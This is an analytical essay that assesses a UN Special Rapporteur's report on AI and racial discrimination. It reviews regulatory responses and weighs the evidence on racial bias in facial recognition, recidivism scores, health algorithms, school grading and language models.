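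Ashwini K.P. would answer with her point about proxies and her safeguards for racial data. Both sides could accept a bank keeping race out of its lending model while an auditor uses a separate, protected sample to check whether the model refuses some groups more often. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use data on racial origin to detect and correct bias if no other data would suffice, but they must delete the data afterwards.

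The harder disagreement is over what the bank should do after the auditor finds a gap. If the bank chooses a different model because it refuses fewer Black applicants, a strict believer in colour-blindness will say the bank has made a decision based on race. Ashwini K.P. would say that keeping the old model after learning what it does continues the discrimination. An audit can't settle this, because both sides may accept its figures.

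The Trump administration also opposes language used in the report. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats incorporating ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into models as a distortion. The order reasonably objects to models that had changed the race of historical figures in pictures, since a user who asks for a historical scene should get an accurate one. But Ashwini K.P. wants regulation based on "a comprehensive understanding of systemic racism" (para. 68(b)), which is hard to reconcile with the order.

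The gap is smaller in practice, because the order covers what language models produce and doesn't forbid agencies from comparing a system's error rates by race. In April 2025, the White House budget office also told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects on civil rights and, where appropriate, offer human review and a chance to appeal. Ashwini K.P. asks for similar protections, but with explicit criteria for racial bias.

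### Binding rules, voluntary standards and bans

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that legislators write laws slowly and know less about AI than the people who build it. A law that names current techniques may not cover those introduced a year later, while an industry body can revise a technical standard in months. Voluntary standards also let governments see which practices work before making them compulsory. India and Japan have largely relied on such standards, and Ashwini K.P. accepts that they can show companies how to carry out a legal duty (para. 68(c)).

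People harmed by an AI system usually cannot sue a company for breaking a voluntary promise. A careful company may also lose business to one that skips testing. These are good reasons for binding rules wherever a mistake can cause someone to lose their job or liberty, but weaker reasons for the duty in paragraph 68(d) to assess "all" AI technologies.

Bans make most sense when testing cannot remove the harm, but they also remove benefits. The Delhi police, for example, reportedly used facial recognition to trace thousands of missing children. The EU has tried to balance harms and benefits by combining bans, binding duties and voluntary codes, with exceptions for the police. Its AI Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but they may use it to search for kidnapping victims, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act.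 A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

The EU delegation could have defended these exceptions in July 2024. Few people would want the police to ignore a camera that could find an abducted child, and prior approval is a real safeguard. Other exceptions are harder to defend on those grounds. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, but not at border checks. Police and migration authorities also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Secrecy may stop criminals from evading a system, but it also makes unfair treatment harder for migrants and suspects to discover. Paragraph 56 remains valid on this point, and the EU delegation did not answer it.

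### Later texts at the United Nations

Other UN bodies have since taken up AI and racism. *Fulfilling the economic, social and cultural rights of people of African descent* (2024), by the UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent, warns of an "alarming gap" between the spread of AI and its governance. Yet it twice calls these technologies "inherently neutral and objective" (paras. 3 and 20), a belief that Ashwini K.P. criticises.

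The difference is smaller than it looks. The Working Group adds that people build their own biases into the technology, so both bodies expect biased systems. But the Working Group's wording suggests that AI would be harmless if the people behind it were unprejudiced, and the feedback loops in predictive policing contradict this.

At a conference in Doha on 27 May 2025, Ashwini K.P. said that governments must ban AI systems with unacceptable risks, according to the Gulf Times' *Develop AI regulatory frameworks to ensure rights, inclusion of marginalised, says expert* (2025). Her report had only asked states to consider bans. She also called for "data minimisation", the principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. This is in some tension with her report's call for more data on race, and an auditor would have to show why each item was necessary.

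On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. He writes that the preamble lists non-discrimination among the rights at risk and mentions victims of racism among the people whom AI may harm. Ashwini K.P. had found less about race in the UN advisory body's interim report of 2023.

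The resolution is weaker than the binding duty Ashwini had proposed. It calls on states to consider human rights when writing their AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm, and its preamble encourages human rights due diligence. Shany's summary mentions the work of the Council's independent experts in general but not Ashwini's report, so there is no good basis for crediting her with the wording on racism.

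Ashwini K.P. has since moved on to other subjects. The UN Human Rights Council's *Item 9* (2026), a programme entry for the debate of 2 July 2026, lists racism and sport as the subject of her report for that session.

Two days after the Council adopted the resolution, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said in Geneva that AI was "already reproducing human biases" and could deepen systemic racism against Africans and people of African descent. allAfrica's *UN Rights Chief Warns AI Bias, Police Discrimination Are Deepening Systemic Racism* (2026), which carries the speech, contains no reference to the 2024 report. Türk also said that fewer than a quarter of countries have comprehensive anti-discrimination laws. This is a serious problem for governments that plan to manage AI through existing law, because in most countries a person who could prove that an algorithm had discriminated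 might still have no law that covers the case.

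## Whether the evidence supports the claim

Ashwini K.P.'s examples show that AI systems can reproduce racial disparities, but few of them show that the systems make those disparities worse.

She offers them as "clear evidence" that AI is already contributing to racial discrimination (para. 24), and she writes elsewhere that AI can both perpetuate and deepen it (para. 6). Showing that AI deepens discrimination takes more evidence than showing that AI perpetuates it. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse Black applicants more often than White applicants, and the bank replaces the officers with software that leaves the gap unchanged. The software perpetuates the disparity, but would deepen it only if the gap grew. To show that software perpetuates a disparity, a researcher needs its results for each group. Showing that the software deepens the disparity also requires knowing what people would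 have decided about the same applicants.

### Facial recognition

The best-known study in the report's footnotes is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The companies had greatly reduced these errors by the time of a follow-up audit in 2019. But the report cites the study in a paragraph about finding a person in a police database (para. 26), which is a different task from telling women from men.

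Two figures in paragraph 27 are weaker evidence than they seem. The first is that 90 per cent of people arrested in Brazilian cities through facial recognition were of African descent. It comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a Brazilian research network, which counted 151 such arrests between March and October 2019. The network knew the person's race in only 42 cases, and 38 of those people were Black, a category that in Brazil usually includes people of mixed race. About half of the arrests were in the state of Bahia, where roughly four in five residents are Black by this definition. The count also doesn't show how many of the arrests were mistaken.

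The report also cites the Delhi system's 2 per cent accuracy, a figure the Delhi police gave the city's High Court in 2018, when they were using the software to look for missing children. The low rate may mean that most of the children were not in the database. The figure can't show how often the software matches an innocent person to a suspect, or whether this happens more often to minorities.

Better evidence appeared after the report. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database for faces from crime scenes. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 police photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White people. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it reports no match.

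| Group | Searches that returned a wrong person (threshold 0.8) | Searches that found the right person (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The wrong-person column covers searches for volunteers who were not in the database. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The White figure amounts to about one mistaken search, which is too few to give a reliable ratio between the groups, but the difference is statistically significant. As the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false match harms someone in the database who looks similar, not the unknown person in the crime-scene picture.

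At the higher threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed about 8 per cent of the people it should have found. The size of the racial gap therefore depended on a setting that the police could choose. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a system already known to be biased. This supports Ashwini K.P.'s argument more strongly than anything in her own section on facial recognition, because people knew about the disparity and kept it.

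The software was also an old version, which its maker released in 2020 and has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its chosen replacement reports that, at some settings, the new software was highly accurate with no significant variation between groups.

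Results for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, are similar. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no significant ethnic difference in false alerts at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, but a significant one at 50 and below. The finding at 55 is modest because only three volunteers set off a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. None of the three was White, which would happen by chance about one time in five if every volunteer were equally likely to set off a false alert.

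Newer software has not removed the problem everywhere. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, explains that false matches can vary by group even when the photographs are good, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to two different people from one group than to two from another. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results. In a June talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), NIST's Patrick Grother gave an extreme example in which searches produced a false match for 1 in 16 women born in East Asia and about 1 in 1,300 men born in Eastern Europe. But NIST found in 2019 that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a police force need not give up accuracy to use a fairer one.

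Paragraph 27 reports that this has increased arrests of Black people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026. The true number is probably higher, since police often don't disclose that they used the software. The nine cases prove serious harm to the people arrested but can't establish a national increase in arrests.

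Human identification has a racial bias too. Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined decades of experiments in 2001 and found that people were about one and a half times as likely to mistake a stranger of another race for someone they had seen before as they were to mistake a stranger of their own race. Grother considers software far better than people at matching unfamiliar faces, especially faces from a group the viewer rarely sees. Software may well reduce racial error when the task is to compare two photographs. But a witness cannot look through 19 million custody photographs, and a database search can find an innocent lookalike in another city whom the police would otherwise never have suspected. Studies of photograph pairs do not measure this added risk of wrongful suspicion, which is greatest for groups with many people in the database.

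Officers are supposed to check a facial recognition match before they act on it. British police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches. This is some of the best available evidence that misplaced trust in technology does harm, though an officer can misunderstand a procedure without believing that the software is neutral.

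### Scores for reoffending

Paragraph 36 refers to an American study in which risk scores wrongly labelled people of African descent as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people. The claim has no footnote, but its wording closely matches ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* (2016), which Ashwini K.P. cites two paragraphs earlier. *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime.

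ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares defendants' risk scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over the next two years. It counts any score above "low" as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of the Black defendants and 23 per cent of the White ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28 per cent of the Black defendants and 48 per cent of the White ones as low risk.

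Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS was unbiased because its predictions were right about equally often for both groups. ProPublica's own figures show similar accuracy, with 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged White defendants arrested again. ProPublica answered that the program looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

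Both were describing the same results correctly. An invented example shows how that is possible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) |

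The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. It is more than twice as high in group A as in group B, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are right and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The tool correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and these fall on the 1 − *p* who do not reoffend. So:

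false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false positive rate. Wrongly flagging eight more people in group B would roughly equalise the rates, but then only 54 per cent of the flags in that group would be right.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores in general. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) uses COMPAS to explain that a score that means the same thing for every group cannot also have equal error rates, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Reoffending rates differed in Broward County, where ProPublica's tables show new arrests for 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants.

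Those percentages are too high because ProPublica made a mistake in putting its data together. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction hardly changes the false positive rates, so the finding that paragraph 36 repeats still holds. But much of the gap would appear with any predictor, human or machine, that was equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each. For such a predictor, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.6 to 1 with the rates in ProPublica's tables, compared with the 1.9 to 1 that the journalists found. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS missed a larger share of White reoffenders than of Black reoffenders. A gap in false positive rates is therefore not by itself a sign that the software added bias.

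A more serious problem is that ProPublica and Northpointe both measured arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the tool's flags count as correct only because of that policing. Ashwini K.P. makes this point in paragraph 35, and it is a better argument than the one based on error rates. Relying on arrests also makes the dispute hard to settle, because a tool that copies a bias in arrests will look accurate when researchers check it against arrests.

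She is less fair about violent crime. The report calls COMPAS's scores very unreliable because only 20 per cent of the people it flagged for violence were later arrested for it. But violent crime is rare, so even a useful tool will usually be wrong when it flags someone for violence. COMPAS ranked defendants by their risk of violence about as well as it ranked them by their risk of any crime, although it did neither very well.

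### Judges and police without the software

Untrained people make much the same errors as COMPAS. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked volunteers on the internet to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants that left out their race. The volunteers were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. Their false positive rates were 37 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for White ones, while those of COMPAS were 40 and 25 per cent. This suggests that COMPAS mostly reproduced a disparity that human predictions would also have produced, though it may have widened it slightly.

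Software might even do better than judges. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used data on defendants in New York City to simulate letting an algorithm decide whom to release before trial. The algorithm could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing the rate at which defendants missed court, and reduced racial disparities at the same time.

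That was a simulation, however, and real judges can ignore an algorithm. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined bail decisions in Kentucky after a 2011 law made judges consider risk scores. It found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black, even among defendants with the same moderate risk. An audit of the score alone would have missed this. The finding also casts some doubt on the idea that people defer to technology because they think it is neutral, since these judges deferred selectively.

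Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler tested predictive policing in Los Angeles by randomly assigning days to patrol maps drawn by either an algorithm or human crime analysts. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), they reported no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found the company that sold the software, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Because the analysts worked from similar crime records, the trial could show that the algorithm was no worse than they were, but not that either was fair. It was also too short to rule out a slow feedback loop.

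### Health care

Paragraph 40 describes algorithms that use past health costs as a proxy for medical need. It has no footnote either, but it fits *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. This is probably the strongest study behind any example in the report. The study covered about 43,500 White and 6,000 Black patients at a large American hospital. An algorithm scored each patient, and the hospital offered extra care to those with high scores.

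The algorithm predicted costs quite accurately for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When they worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

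Here the researchers could measure illness, which was what the hospital cared about, and show that the algorithm went wrong by predicting something else. There is no such measure for crime. But the study doesn't establish what doctors would have done without the algorithm. They might have overlooked the same patients, for the same reasons that the health system had spent less on them.

The childbirth calculator in paragraph 41 openly used race to estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than otherwise similar White women, a pattern its designers had found in past births. Critics objected that race was probably standing in for other things, including the quality of care, and that a low estimate could discourage doctors from offering the choice. In 2021 the calculator's developers published a version without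 race or ethnicity that predicted about as well, which makes the original hard to defend. But Ashwini K.P. goes further than her source when she writes that the calculator discouraged clinicians, "leading to higher rates of caesarean sections". The study she cites did not measure how many caesareans it had caused.

Pulse oximeters, which she discusses under the heading of AI-enabled devices (para. 43), do not need AI. They estimate the oxygen in the blood from how much light passes through a finger, and skin pigment absorbs some of that light. Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared the devices with blood tests in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). When the device read 92 to 96 per cent, which looks fairly safe, Black patients had dangerously low oxygen in about 12 per cent of cases and White patients in about 4 per cent. This is an important example of biased technology,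 and the readings could bias any AI system that learns from them, but it isn't evidence about AI.

For skin cancer, the report cites a survey of image collections that found very few pictures of dark skin (para. 42). This shortage suggests that software will do worse on dark skin, but doesn't show how often it is wrong. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues measured such errors in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). Three algorithms did worse on dark skin, and so did dermatologists looking at the same images. Dermatologists often label the pictures that such software learns from, so their errors and the software's are not independent.

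### Education

The British grading formula of 2020 was unfair to many pupils, but the evidence in paragraph 46 concerns income and type of school, not race. The formula was a statistical procedure that adjusted grades to fit each school's past results, and it didn't learn in the way that modern AI does. It lowered about 39 per cent of the grades that teachers in England had proposed, not the grades of 40 per cent of students, as the report states. Fee-paying schools have more small classes, where the formula had too little data and so relied more on teachers' generous predictions.

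The regulator, Ofqual, compared the results with earlier years and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias, including by ethnicity. This is a weak defence, because a formula built to repeat past results will usually pass such a test. The formula is still a case of reproducing past inequality, almost by design. A talented pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a university place even if the national gap between groups stayed the same.

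Ashwini K.P. also writes that tools for predicting academic success often rate minorities as less likely to succeed (para. 44). *Are algorithms biased in education?* (2024), a study in her footnotes by Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman and Yifeng Song, complicates this claim. It examined models for American community colleges and found that if colleges used them to choose students for extra support, the bias would leave fewer Black students near the cut-off with that support, because the models overestimated their chances of success. Black students could still have lower ratings on average, but the harm would come from colleges failing to notice who needed help. Raising every Black student's predicted success would make this harm worse.

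### Language models

The report's case against large language models is thin. It says that they work less well outside English, which may have racial effects (para. 47), and that software for catching students who use AI "may contain algorithmic bias" (para. 48). There was already evidence for the second point. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran 91 essays by foreign learners of English through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The study shows bias by language background, which overlaps with race but is not the same.

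Two months after the report, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published much more direct evidence in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models, including GPT-4, the same content in standard American English and in African American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. This bias persisted after training that had made the models say more positive things about Black people when asked directly.

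Tests of large language models in hiring have found opposite racial biases. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models favoured women and scored Black men lower, with differences of roughly one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported that the models they tested showed little bias when the task was simple and the instructions told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 per cent in interview rates.

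Companies have since replaced most of these models, so neither result necessarily holds for current ones. Still, the disagreement shows that the direction of the bias can depend on the model and the wording of the task, and results from a simple test may not carry over to an employer's actual system. The disagreement is also evidence against any claim that AI always disadvantages the same groups that people do. A preference for Black applicants would still be racial discrimination under the treaty definition unless it qualified as a special measure to secure equality.

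Human recruiters are a useful comparison. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. An's study found a penalty of about the same size for Black men, though it measured a different outcome. A company that replaced those recruiters with those models might therefore have seen little change in discrimination against Black men.

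The effect on the whole job market could be larger if many employers used the same model. Kline and his colleagues found that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies, so a Black applicant whom one employer ignored often had a fairer chance at the next. An applicant whom a shared model undervalued could meet the same small penalty at every employer that used it, even if the model's average bias were no worse than that of human recruiters.
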